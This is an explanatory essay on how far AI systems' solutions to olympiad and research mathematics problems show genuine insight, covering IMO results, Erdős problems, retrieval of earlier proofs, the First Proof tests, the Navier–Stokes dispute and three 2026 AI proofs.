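The problem concerns functions f on the positive whole numbers for which f(a) always divides bᵃ − f(b)^f(a), and asks how large f(n) can be compared with n. It can be up to four times as large. Because the condition holds for all a and b, it is natural to start by trying particular values. Setting b equal to a shows that f(a) divides aᵃ. If a is a prime number p, then f(p) must be a power of p, which makes the problem easier to approach. The models took the same approach as people do. Chen's rating of 25 supports Burnham here, against the objection that any solution looks obvious afterwards.

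Problem 6 was to find the smallest number of non-overlapping rectangular tiles that can cover a grid of 2,025 rows and 2,025 columns while leaving exactly one square bare in each row and column. The naive answer is 4,048, but the right answer is 2,112, which no language model found.

### One sentence or paragraphs of algebra

The human and machine solutions differ most clearly on the easiest problem of 2025. In it, n straight lines must cover every dot in a triangular array with n dots along each side. A line is "sunny" if it isn't parallel to any side of the triangle. The task is to find how many of the lines can be sunny.

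The insight is that when n is at least 4, one of the lines must run along a side. The edge of the triangle has 3n − 3 dots, and a line that doesn't run along a side can hit at most two of them. Without a line along a side, the n lines would cover at most 2n edge dots, which is too few. Removing the line along the side and its dots leaves a triangle one size smaller, with one line fewer and the same number of sunny lines. Chen (2025), in *IMO 2025 Solution Notes*, makes this reduction in one sentence. It can be repeated down to n = 3, where there are only six dots and the number of sunny lines can be 0, 1 or 3.

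The models from Google and OpenAI reached the same reduction through paragraphs of algebra. Burnham attributes this to a lack of spatial intuition, because a person can see that removing a side leaves a smaller triangle, while the models had to prove it symbolically. None of the publicly available models that MathArena tested solved the problem.

This is good evidence that the models were working differently from people, but weaker evidence that they lacked the insight. They found the reduction, which is the organising idea, and used the algebra to justify a step that Chen leaves the reader to see. Length was stronger evidence of missing insight in AlphaProof's solution to problem 6, because that solution lacked the organising idea altogether.

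### Why Burnham learned so little

Burnham's main complaint was that the selection of problems was unlucky. The five that the models solved were all rated 25 or lower. In May, Google's Deep Think, an extended reasoning mode for Gemini 2.5 Pro, had already solved a problem rated 30 from the US national olympiad, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 the year before. The remaining problem was so hard that failing to solve it ruled out only extremely rapid progress. The contest had no problems rated between 25 and 50, where a new ability would have been easiest to detect. According to Chen's data, only one other IMO since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or lower.

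Others, including Quanta Magazine, later described the summer of 2025 as an inflection point in what AI could do in mathematics. The scores make this view understandable. *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on competition problems as soon as the problems are released, found that the best models already available scored slightly under 40% on the same olympiad paper, where five complete solutions are worth 83%.

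Burnham attributes most of this gain to reliability. The experimental models had one submission each and made no logical errors in five long proofs in ordinary language that no program could check. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, quote the IMO's president as saying that the graders found the solutions clear.

The older models were also closer to gold than their scores suggest. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the problem rated 25 in at least one of its four tries and earned substantial partial credit on two others. For each try, it wrote 32 drafts and picked the best through a knockout tournament it judged itself. A professor at the University of California, Los Angeles reported getting all five solutions from the same model with better prompting and checking and no extra training. If the older model could produce these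 proofs with enough attempts and a good way of choosing among them, the gold medals do not show a qualitative break. They may still have been a turning point for mathematicians who wanted a tool they could trust.

### Full marks in 2026

A year later, in July 2026, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu said their models had achieved perfect scores at the IMO in Shanghai, according to GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest* (2026). Xiaohongshu said that the organisers had marked its solutions and that nobody had helped the model during the test. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks. The investor Deedy Das gave the problems to four leading models himself and reported that each scored 42 out of 42.

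Gold-medal scores were also becoming cheap. *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, published by the coding-tool maker Cline, reports a test of eight models on the 2026 problems, with the proofs graded blind. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which anyone can download, scored 30 points, one more than gold required. Its run cost 12 cents. A run with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cost about 140 times as much.

A perfect score is more informative than the 2025 result because it leaves no hard problem unsolved. Burnham had said beforehand that solving five or six problems would unambiguously break new ground if some of them could not be solved by laborious, routine work. Whether the 2026 scores meet that standard depends on what the hardest problems required and how the models solved them. GMA News and Cline report scores and costs, but neither describes an idea in any of the solutions or reports that one surprised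 a grader. Cline published records of its runs, so somebody could now do for 2026 what Burnham did for the two previous years.

### What six problems can test

Because olympiad problems are new, a model tested on the day they appear can't have memorised the answers. *MathArena* found strong signs that models had seen the questions of an older American contest, AIME 2024, before being tested on them. But a model could still use obscure background knowledge on a new problem. On one problem from the 2025 US olympiad, several language models recognised a link to Gabriel graphs, a specialised topic that Burnham doubts the organisers expected any contestant to think of. Recognising the link didn't help them solve the problem.

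Some subjects also reveal more about creativity than others. Language models tend to solve geometry problems by converting the diagram into coordinates and working through pages of equations, so a high geometry score may reflect little more than skill at calculation. Combinatorics problems depend less on background knowledge and more often require a fresh idea. Eight of the ten IMOs before 2025 had at least one hard combinatorics problem, but each IMO has only six problems, so a year's evidence about creativity may depend on a single solution.

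Even a particularly good problem can't be used as a test twice. The problem about Turbo the snail was an excellent test in July 2024, when no solution had been published. Solutions have been online ever since, so a model that solves it today may be reproducing one of them.

And olympiads don't test some of the things mathematicians value most. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind, told Semafor in 2024 that good mathematicians also pose questions and find new ways of thinking that open up whole fields. He said AlphaProof had added nothing to mathematical knowledge.

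Buzzard admitted that he could not think of a competition that would satisfy him. If a machine proved a known theorem, he would suspect it had seen the proof, and if it solved a new olympiad problem, he would say it had seen all the techniques. The alternative was to set it something nobody had proved, and he suggested the Riemann hypothesis, adding that everyone knew this was ridiculous.

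## How can one tell whether an apparently new solution already existed?

Giving an AI an apparently unsolved problem does not reliably avoid Buzzard's difficulty. A machine cannot have memorised a solution that does not exist, but in practice mathematicians can only say that they don't know of one, and some apparent firsts for AI have turned out to be decades old.

Retrieval means producing a solution by recalling or adapting one that already exists, with or without citing it. It can be very useful, and adapting an old proof to a new setting may take skill. But retrieval is poor evidence of insight, because somebody else had the idea.

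To show that a proof is new, you would have to rule out every paper, thesis, textbook exercise and forum post that might contain it. Nobody tries to do this for a human author. A mathematician has read only a small part of the literature and can usually say where an idea came from, so referees check the obvious sources and otherwise trust the author. An LLM has been trained on much of what is online and cannot reliably name its sources, so a forgotten paper is a plausible explanation for its proof, though it would be an unlikely one for a person's.

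A Lean certificate is no help with this, because Lean has no record of who proved what.

### Ten "unsolved" problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left more than a thousand problems in papers and letters. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website that marks each as open or solved. A problem marked open may already have a published solution. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) quotes a description of the label as roughly meaning that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one.

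In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke said that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems that were "listed as open" and had made progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, then said that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems that had all been open for decades. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports both statements. GPT-5 had found published solutions that Bloom hadn't known about. He called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation" for this reason, and Weil deleted it.

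Sellke's wording was accurate, and the work was useful because Bloom could now mark the problems as solved. It was also evidence of ability, though only in searching. GPT-5 had recognised that a paper answered a question when specialists had not made the connection.

### Problems 333 and 728

Two months later Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price started giving Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how they learned to present problems as easier than they were, because the model made little progress when they described a problem as unsolved. Early on Christmas morning, Barreto posted a solution to problem 333, which is about sums of sets of whole numbers. He believed it was the first Erdős problem an LLM had solved on its own before any human had. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős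 himself had settled it in a 1977 paper. Barreto said he had made the same mistake once before.

By 4 January 2026, Barreto and Price had a solution to problem 728, which concerns when certain numbers divide others. Barreto used Harmonic's tool Aristotle to confirm the logic was sound. This time nobody could find an earlier proof. But Barreto, who is also one of Feng's coauthors, stresses that the argument closely follows earlier human ones, and it appears to draw on work by the mathematician Pomerance.

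In Problem 728, the theorem was new but the method was not. For Problem 281, an AI solution was announced as new before people found that the literature already contained a solution, though with a different proof. Someone interested in insight might learn more from 281, but a proof can differ from the known one and still use a standard technique.

The mathematician Terence Tao set up a public wiki to track such cases. It lists AI solutions with no known precedent separately from those for which people have found an earlier or similar proof. In a January 2026 post, Tao observed that the more of the work the AI had done, the less difficult or novel the solution tended to be. The solutions AI had produced entirely on its own were short and mostly used standard techniques, and in many cases somebody had already proved a very similar result in a similar way. AI systems solved much harder Erdős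 problems later in the year, so his description applies only to the early solutions.

### From 700 problems to four

Feng and colleagues, a team led by Google DeepMind, carried out the most systematic check of this kind. In December 2025 they ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Gemini Deep Think, on all 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. Aletheia's built-in verifier rejected solutions it classified as wrong. Mathematicians, mostly not specialists in the relevant areas, quickly screened the remaining solutions, and a smaller group of experts then examined the best candidates.

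| Stage | Problems remaining |
|---|---|
| Listed as open | 700 |
| Passed by the AI verifier | 212 |
| Kept after the first human screening | 27 |
| Correct and answering the intended question | 13 |
| No earlier solution found | 4 |

The mathematicians could not give a clear verdict on 12 of the 212 answers. Of the other 200 answers, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct. But 50 of those 63 answered a question that Erdős had not meant to ask, often a trivial one. Sometimes the website or Erdős himself had misstated the problem, but more often Aletheia had misinterpreted a technical term.

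The hardest step for the experts was finding out whether anyone had already solved the problems. At one point they believed that nine of Aletheia's solutions were new. The number fell as they searched further, showed the results to outside experts and then published them. Each time, it fell because someone found earlier work in the literature, not because the mathematics was wrong.

Old solutions were in places where few people would look. A passing remark in a 1981 paper answers problem 1089, but its authors seem not to have realised that they had solved an Erdős problem. Problem 397 is a variant of a question from China's 2012 IMO team selection test. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, used together, later found the same counterexample to 397 that Aletheia had found.

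In five of the nine cases with earlier solutions, Aletheia found the answer in the literature. In the other four, it produced a solution and people found the precedent afterwards. Feng and colleagues read Aletheia's reasoning records for those four cases and concluded that it had not taken the solutions directly from the earlier papers. However, it might have absorbed the ideas during training or from an intermediate source, a danger they call "subconscious plagiarism". A reasoning record can show that a model looked something up, but not where it learned an idea that it wrote down without comment.

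The experts thought that none of the four surviving solutions would make a research paper by itself. Two settled only part of a problem, and a third, to problem 652, followed immediately from published results. The solution to problem 1051 was the best. It uses a classical idea but does not seem to follow any particular human argument. Feng and colleagues think it plausible that people had already found even the remaining solutions but not bothered to publish them.

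This rate of rediscovery does not apply to famous conjectures. Feng and colleagues say the problems Aletheia resolved had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult, and an easy answer to an obscure question can sit unnoticed in an old paper. If someone had already proved a famous conjecture, many specialists would probably know. They would be less likely to recognise a technique borrowed from another field, so a proof of a famous conjecture could still use a retrieved technique.

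### First Proof

Eleven mathematicians tried to avoid the problem by asking questions whose answers were supposedly not online. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) contains ten questions that had come up in their own research and that they had already solved, with proofs of about five pages or less. They released the questions in early February, posted encrypted solutions and released the key a week later. AI systems could search the internet freely. The organisers wanted to test the ability to solve problems separately from the ability to find existing solutions.

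They had first tried about 20 candidate questions on AI systems and dropped any question for which this turned up an answer they hadn't known about. They also told the companies not to train on their data, though Google retained it for three days and OpenAI for 30.

In the team's own tests, Gemini and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro solved two of the ten problems. OpenAI initially thought an unreleased model of its own had solved six. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI withdraws one of these and estimates that at least five are probably right. That figure is not comparable with the team's, because OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that the model retry promising strategies and, for some problems, chose the best of several attempts.

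### The technique missing from Kolda's solution

Tamara Kolda, an applied mathematician, contributed the tenth question, which concerns a large multidimensional table of data with many missing entries. Fitting a certain kind of model to the table means solving a system of nr equations, and the usual direct method takes a number of steps proportional to n³r³. Kolda asked for a faster method that starts with a guess and repeatedly improves it. Solvers also had to choose a preconditioner, an approximation to the system that makes the guesses converge sooner, and explain why the procedure would be efficient.

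Gemini and ChatGPT both solved Kolda's question, which was new and whose answer had never been online. Both used a technique that was not in the expert's own solution but had already been published, and neither system cited the earlier work. Their solutions are therefore weaker evidence of insight than they first appear.

In *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, Kolda explains that she suspected a known result only because the two AI solutions were similar. She then had to track down the source herself. If she had tested only one system, she might well have credited it with the idea.

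The similarity alone proved nothing, since two solvers may use the same method because it is the natural one. It gave Kolda a reason to look, and the published source settled the matter. The systems still deserve some credit for recognising that the technique applied to her problem. Kolda says AI can often do this even when the literature uses different terminology or a solution has to be pieced together from several sources. In her experience, AI is more likely to succeed when the general approach is more common.

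### The second batch

The organisers ran a stricter test in early summer, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). They used ten new problems from outside contributors, with human proofs of up to eight pages, to test ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three systems that university teams had built on commercial models. The organisers ran every system themselves, with no human input during the runs, and 30 specialists refereed the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written each one.

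At least one system produced an acceptable solution to seven of the ten problems, meaning one that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. No system got far with a geometry problem contributed by Larry Guth. The referees also judged originality and citations, and flagged missing or incorrect references in at least 23 of the 39 solutions.

The clearest case of retrieval involved a problem about Möbius bands. You make one by giving a strip of paper a half twist and joining its ends. Richard Schwartz had recently proved that the strip must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide, settling a 1977 conjecture. For First Proof, he posed a version about bands made of triangles that stretch in some directions and shrink in others, so that nobody could simply apply his theorem. An AI system would have to find its own proof, or recognise that his paper was relevant and adapt its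 argument.

Three systems solved the problem, and all three translated Schwartz's argument. Some of the solutions followed his paper almost line by line and used his labels B, T, D and H. Two did not cite it, and the third cited it only as background to a different part of the proof. Labels are useful evidence because the mathematics doesn't dictate them. Two people may independently have the same idea, but they are much less likely to choose the same labels.

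One of these solutions also contained a construction from six triangles that surprised the referees. A single proof can therefore be partly retrieved and partly original, so it makes little sense to give one verdict on the whole proof.

It was harder to tell for a problem in computability theory, which studies what computers can and cannot calculate. Two solutions resembled published work by Dan Turetsky but did not mention it. The referees thought it fairly likely that the systems had drawn on his work, partly because the problem shared keywords with the title of one of his papers.

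In other cases, a system appears to have had an idea of its own. One problem involves a set of weights that add up to 1 and a coin for each weight, which lands heads with probability p. The task is to find the values of p for which the weights whose coins land heads total at least p with probability at least p. The contributors' main idea was to connect this with a decades-old conjecture about sums of numbers. A published partial result on that conjecture then gave them an answer for all p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. The best AI solution lacked this connection and so could not use that result. But it proved that the condition holds for p = 2/n, where n is any whole number of at least 6, which the referees believed was new. Missing the relevant literature weakened the solution, but it also makes retrieval a less convincing explanation for the part that worked.

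### Unpublished drafts and the Navier–Stokes proof

An unpublished idea can still reach an AI system if somebody types it in. This possibility is central to the dispute over OpenAI's September 2026 proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down under a smooth outside force. The question is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million reward.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working towards the same goal. In August they proved a similar breakdown for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without internal friction. Their approach, which also involves an outside force, came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster says that he and Alpöge had put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. They announced their result on 7 September, and OpenAI announced its own the next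 day.

Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports why Buckmaster is concerned. He knew of almost nobody else using this approach, and OpenAI started its project after rumours about the pair's work began to spread. He says he got no answer when he asked whether OpenAI's model had been trained on their Codex sessions. He also says he does not know whether OpenAI used their data and is not accusing anyone, and he has called for an independent investigation. He also alleges that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical research, twice pushed for Alpöge to be left off a paper. Bubeck has called the allegations "false and inflammatory."

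*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives OpenAI's account. On 1 September, OpenAI heard a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved, and only later realised that the rumour was connected with Buckmaster and Alpöge. It set its agents to work on all the open Millennium problems. Some groups tried to prove that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations always stay smooth, while others tried to disprove it. The agents also settled a version of the Euler question with no outside force, a different result from the pair's. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and it recognises the pair's priority on the version with a force.

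OpenAI first said that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. A day later, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, it said that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system, through training or otherwise. Those two months include the pair's breakthrough in August, but not the drafts they had written earlier in the year.

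The proof itself also provides some evidence. In September, Quanta Magazine reported that both teams had relied heavily on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work. By mid-October, several groups of experts who had read OpenAI's proof thought it took a different route. IT之家's *OpenAI 纳维-斯托克斯方程证明方法被指与官方叙事不符*, a Chinese report on *Scientific American*'s coverage, quotes the mathematician Gonzalo Cao-Labora as saying that the resemblance may be largely superficial. If so, there is much less support for Buckmaster's suspicion, which was based on the two teams having used the same rare approach. The mismatch that Hansen's team found between OpenAI's paper and its Lean code complicates the comparison, since there may be two different proofs to compare.

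Even by OpenAI's account, its team had a hint in the form of a rumour that somebody had solved the problem. Such a rumour suggests that a famous problem is within reach and worth an enormous amount of computing, even though it contains no mathematics. OpenAI said a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million.

Nothing made public shows that the pair's drafts contributed to the proof, but outsiders cannot inspect the training data to rule it out. The same uncertainty could arise in other cases, because researchers now put much of their unpublished work into commercial AI tools. Im (2026), in *The Million-Dollar Question of AI-Driven Research*, warns that the law offers these researchers little protection. For example, trade secret law might not apply if a court decided that they had given up secrecy by submitting their work to such a tool.

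### Ruling out retrieval

A literature search has to look for the mathematics as well as the wording, because an old solution may be a special case of a more general theorem or use the vocabulary of another field. Language models are good at this kind of search, so it makes sense to have one look for precedents before asking specialists. Failing to find a precedent is stronger evidence of novelty when many people know the subject well. It also becomes stronger evidence with time, since precedents can turn up later. Feng and colleagues saw their count keep falling after they had published it.

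Comparing independent runs can show where to look for an earlier source, as it did for Kolda. Ideally, the runs should use models from different companies. All three systems that reproduced Schwartz's argument relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, so their agreement is less informative than it seems. Models from different companies are trained on much of the same literature, so an odd step that they share may point to a common source. Outsiders need both the model and the prompts to make this comparison, and OpenAI released neither for its hundreds of results in October 2026. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, said that people should treat claims about solving problems with a single prompt as unverified until others can replicate them.

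A model's training cutoff is the date of the latest web data used to train it. If the only source of an idea appeared after that date, and the model had no internet access, it cannot have read the source. The cutoff does not rule out an older source that nobody has noticed, or material that a system can look up. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents, for example, could read a stored copy of the internet. Epoch AI records when problems in its Erdős benchmark are solved elsewhere, and what the solutions are, because later models may train on them once they are published.

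Unpublished problems are the best protection if the people who set them are careful. Before the second batch of First Proof, contributors tried their problems on AI models under an arrangement that prevented the companies from keeping the data. The organisers dropped one candidate because a model immediately reduced it to a published result, and another because a model found a paper from which the answer followed quickly. They also asked contributors to write down beforehand what was new in their own solutions and how hard they thought the problems were. Schwartz wrote that a correct solution unlike his own would leave him "wildly impressed," but none of the systems produced one.

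## Which AI proofs of 2026 surprised specialists, and what was new in them?

Three AI results impressed specialists in the spring and summer of 2026: a bound on certain sets of whole numbers (April), a disproof of a conjecture about points in the plane (May) and a theorem about the zeros of the zeta function (August). Nobody has found an earlier proof of any of them. All three proofs rely heavily on published work, so how much insight they show depends on what the AI systems added to it.

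### Problem 1196

A *primitive set* is a set of whole numbers in which no member divides another. The primes form one, and so do the numbers from 101 to 200. Erdős gave each primitive set a score, the sum of 1/(a log a) over its members a, where log is the natural logarithm. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University proved in 2022 that the primes have the highest possible score, about 1.64. In 1966 Erdős and two colleagues conjectured that the score can't be much above 1 if every member is large. Lichtman had also tried to prove this, but could only lower the limit to about 1.399.

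In April 2026 Liam Price, Barreto's collaborator on earlier Erdős problems, gave the question to GPT-5.4 Pro in a single prompt, without knowing the problem's history, and the model produced a proof. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* quotes Tao as saying that everyone who had worked on the problem began with a standard sequence of moves, and that they "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one." The model used a formula well known in related parts of mathematics, but nobody had thought to apply it to this kind of question.

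Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, including Price, Lichtman and Tao (2026), compare the two routes in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*. They think that, in hindsight, much of the earlier work amounts to repeatedly dividing a number by its largest prime factor, so that 12 leads to 4, then 2, then 1. Each number in such a chain divides the one before it, so a primitive set can contain at most one number from the chain.

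The new proof in effect picks the divisor at random. Its formula splits log n into one piece for each prime power that divides n, and the piece for a power of the prime p is log p. For 12, the prime powers are 2, 4 and 3, so log 12 = log 2 + log 2 + log 3. Dividing each piece by log 12 gives the probability of picking that prime power. From 12, the chain divides by 2 to reach 6 with probability 28%, by 4 to reach 3 with probability 28%, and by 3 to reach 4 with probability 44%.

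We can picture water running down from every number to its divisors in these proportions, with 1/(n log n) passing through each number n. For large n, almost exactly as much water reaches n from its multiples as leaves it. Each drop runs through a chain of divisors, so it passes through at most one member of a primitive set, and the set's score is the total amount of water passing through its members. If every member is at least x, all that water must later run down past x. The total running past x is about 1, so the score can't be much more than 1.

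The older approach probably could not have brought the limit down to 1. Lichtman had already shown that the limit is about 1.78 for a looser class of sets, and an argument that used only the largest-prime chain would apply to those sets too.

The proof's ingredients were already known. In 1966, the year of the conjecture, Lubell published a proof that used random chains in much the same way to limit the size of families of sets. The new step was to take the chain's probabilities from this formula, which Alexeev and colleagues think people had overlooked since Erdős's first paper on the subject in 1935.

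People did a good deal to clarify the idea. Lichtman told Scientific American that the raw output was "quite poor" and that an expert had to work out what the model was trying to say. He and Tao then shortened the proof. Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that earlier attempts began by rephrasing the problem in terms of probability, whereas the model kept the original terms. Tao says its solution still implicitly connects the two. The random chain is therefore partly a human interpretation of the proof, but the weights that make it work came from the model.

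Lichtman compared the proof to a chess opening that nobody had considered because of "human aesthetics and convention." Litt, who had not been impressed by AI's earlier solutions to Erdős problems, called this one "reasonably interesting."

### Many pairs of points at distance 1

The unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946, asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. Evenly spaced points on a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős did better by using a longer distance that occurs in more directions. For example, 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a typical point in a large grid has 16 others at a distance of √65. Shrinking the grid until that distance becomes 1 gives about 8n pairs.

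Numbers that are sums of two squares in more ways give even more pairs, but they need a much larger grid. Erdős got at most n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards 0 as n grows, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. He conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better.

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal general-purpose model had disproved the conjecture. For some fixed δ greater than 0, and for infinitely many n, there are arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs. Will Sawin of Princeton showed that δ can be 0.014. Alon and colleagues' simplified proof gives a δ of only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed δ greater than 0 is enough to disprove the conjecture.

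The construction is easiest to follow with complex numbers, where a + bi stands for the point (a, b). Two points are 1 apart when their difference is a number of absolute value 1, such as (3 + 4i)/5. Suppose we have k such numbers, and a set of n points in which adding any of these numbers to a point usually gives another point of the set. Each point then has about k neighbours at distance 1, which makes about kn/2 pairs. Refuting the conjecture requires k to grow like a fixed power of n.

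Such numbers come from primes that split into two factors. For example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i), and dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5. This has absolute value 1 because the two factors are mirror images and so have the same size. In Erdős's grid of numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers, each suitable prime provides only one such pair of factors. He therefore needed more and larger primes to get more directions, and each one made the grid much larger.

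The model kept the primes fixed and changed the number system. Adding the roots of a polynomial to the fractions gives a larger system called a number field, and in a big enough field a single prime can split into many pairs of factors. In one example from Alon and colleagues, 101 splits into f pairs, where f can be as large as one likes. There are 2^f ways to take one factor from each pair, and more if one also uses powers of the factors. Not every combination corresponds to a number in the field, but enough do to give very many numbers with absolute value 1.

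We can read an element of such a field as a complex number in f essentially different ways. The proof takes elements whose f readings each lie inside a disc of fixed size, then plots one reading of each element in the plane. In the fields the model chose, an element with absolute value 1 in one reading has absolute value 1 in all of them. Adding it to a point moves each of the point's readings by only 1, so enough points stay inside the discs.

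The number of points and the number of directions both grow exponentially with f. If one quantity grows like 10^f and another like 2^f, the second is always the same power of the first (about 0.3), however large f becomes. This is how the construction gets a fixed δ, although δ is much smaller than 0.3 because many points near the edges lose their neighbours.

The method needs ever larger fields whose elements do not become too thinly spread. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had already shown how to build infinite towers of such fields, in which each field contains the one before. Number theorists had used these towers to design codes and pack spheres in many dimensions. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar argument to produce elements from splitting primes. The new idea was to let the field grow without limit in a problem about the plane.

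Sawin explains why this was hard to think of. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to replace his number system with one fixed larger field, but every fixed field gives essentially the same bound Erdős already had. Someone who tried a few larger fields would see no improvement, and so would have no reason to try an infinite sequence of them.

### Could a group of experts have found it?

Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, thinks four unlikely things would have had to coincide for a person to find the construction. A good mathematician would have had to spend significant time on the problem, seriously try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős had repeatedly said was true, think other number fields worth exploring, and know enough about them to see that existing theory provided the towers.

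Most of these conditions require time, persistence or wide reading, and AI systems have plenty of all three. The idea that other number fields were worth exploring looks more like an insight, but people had come close to it. Jacob Tsimerman, one of Bloom's coauthors, had briefly looked for a counterexample in number fields of limited size. He had thought of letting the size grow, but considered this "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

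Arul Shankar thinks the proof shows that current models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them through. He bases this partly on the model's record of its reasoning, which OpenAI has published in abridged form. Most of it consists of attempts to build a counterexample. The model went through a wide range of ideas quickly, then worked methodically towards the proof once it reached the crucial one. At one point, it wrote that extremal arrangements might require algebraic numbers of enormous degree, and that this might be a source of counterexamples. This suggests that it had a reason for letting the fields grow and didn't stumble on the idea.

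Melanie Matchett Wood is more cautious. She believes that if somebody had assembled experts like those who wrote *Remarks* to look for a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent studying the model's proof. But she adds that without the AI's claim, nobody had a particular reason to assemble such a group or look for a counterexample.

In Wood's thought experiment, her group already knows that the conjecture is false and which kind of expertise the problem needs. The model had to work out both, so even if she is right, it may have had an original idea. Tsimerman's failed attempt is some evidence against her, though he worked alone and not for long. Shankar calls the proof very "human", so he isn't claiming that it was beyond people.

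She also points out that the model's paper did not properly cite several closely related ideas that the model had in some sense already encountered. The paper's contribution is therefore easier to find in how it combined the ideas than in the ideas themselves.

### From 41.6% to 67.2% of the zeros

The zeta function turns one complex number into another. The numbers it turns into 0 are called its zeros, and they determine how the primes are distributed. (Here "zeros" excludes some trivial ones that mathematicians already understand.) The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros lie on one vertical line, the critical line. Without a proof of the hypothesis, mathematicians had long been working out what proportion of the zeros they could prove to be on the line.

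The usual approach multiplies the zeta function by a shorter sum that evens out its large swings, then detects zeros on the line from averages of the result. *Optimising Selberg's method for critical zeros* (2026) calls such methods local. Mathematicians had used them to prove that more than a third of the zeros lie on the line in 1974, and raised that proportion to two fifths in 1989 and about 41.7% in 2020.

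Hugh Montgomery had taken a different approach in 1973, studying how the zeros are spaced. He showed that at least two thirds of them are *simple*, meaning they do not coincide with other zeros, but he had to assume the Riemann hypothesis, which already puts every zero on the line. His argument adds up one term for each pair of zeros, then drops the unwanted terms. This gives a valid bound if every zero is on the line, because then no term is negative. Zeros off the line can produce negative terms, so dropping terms is not justified without the hypothesis.

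By 2024 other mathematicians had shown that Montgomery's formula for the sum holds without assuming the Riemann hypothesis. Daniel Goldston and Ade Irma Suriajaya then identified the negative terms as the remaining obstacle and asked what would follow if someone could remove it.

An unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude removed it in August 2026. *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (Alpöge and Furman, 2026) presents the proof, which Claude discovered and wrote and Alpöge and Furman checked. Claude combined the information about all the zeros in one large matrix, a square table of numbers, without imposing a condition on each term. A matrix of this kind has associated numbers called eigenvalues, which can be positive or negative. Each zero on the line contributes at most one positive eigenvalue. Zeros off the line come in pairs, and each pair contributes at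 most one positive and one negative eigenvalue.

Suppose there are N zeros in the range. Montgomery's formula implies that the eigenvalues add up to about N and their squares to about 4N/3. By a standard inequality, the number of positive eigenvalues is then at least N² ÷ (4N/3), or 3N/4. If a proportion x of the zeros lies on the line, the zeros can contribute at most xN + (1 − x)N/2 positive eigenvalues. This reaches 3N/4 only if x is at least 1/2, which is well above the old record. A sharper inequality gives two thirds, and a refinement known from Montgomery's work raises this to 67.25%.

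Claude found the argument while attempting the Riemann hypothesis itself, at the request of Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician. According to Anthropic, Claude's first 650 ideas failed. In a second session, Claude coordinated about 60 copies of itself and assigned one to limit the number of negative eigenvalues. Enrico Bombieri had observed in 2000 that these count the pairs off the line. The copy found that the calculation it had been given was uninformative, so it counted the positive eigenvalues instead and got one half. Another copy found the sharper inequality the next day.

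This account comes from Anthropic, but the company has published detailed transcripts, so outsiders can check where the idea appeared. According to Alpöge and Furman, two of the copies produced the two key steps, 13 supplied supporting ideas, and 30 tried approaches that did not advance the work. The rest reviewed results or drafted the paper.

James Maynard, an Oxford number theorist and Fields medallist, said in Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that the problem had needed "a new real idea", which the result seemed to provide. He also said there was no path from these methods to the Riemann hypothesis. Even a proof that 100% of the zeros lie on the critical line would allow exceptions, as long as their share of the total shrank towards zero.

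*Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line* (Ye, 2026) shows that combining Bombieri's paper with another from 2000, by Ram Murty and Alexandru Zaharescu, would have given the same bound. Bombieri, Murty and Zaharescu were all at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton in spring 2000. Ye was writing after Claude's proof and used an inequality much like Claude's. Still, the ingredients had been available for 26 years, which makes it more striking that no specialist had combined them.

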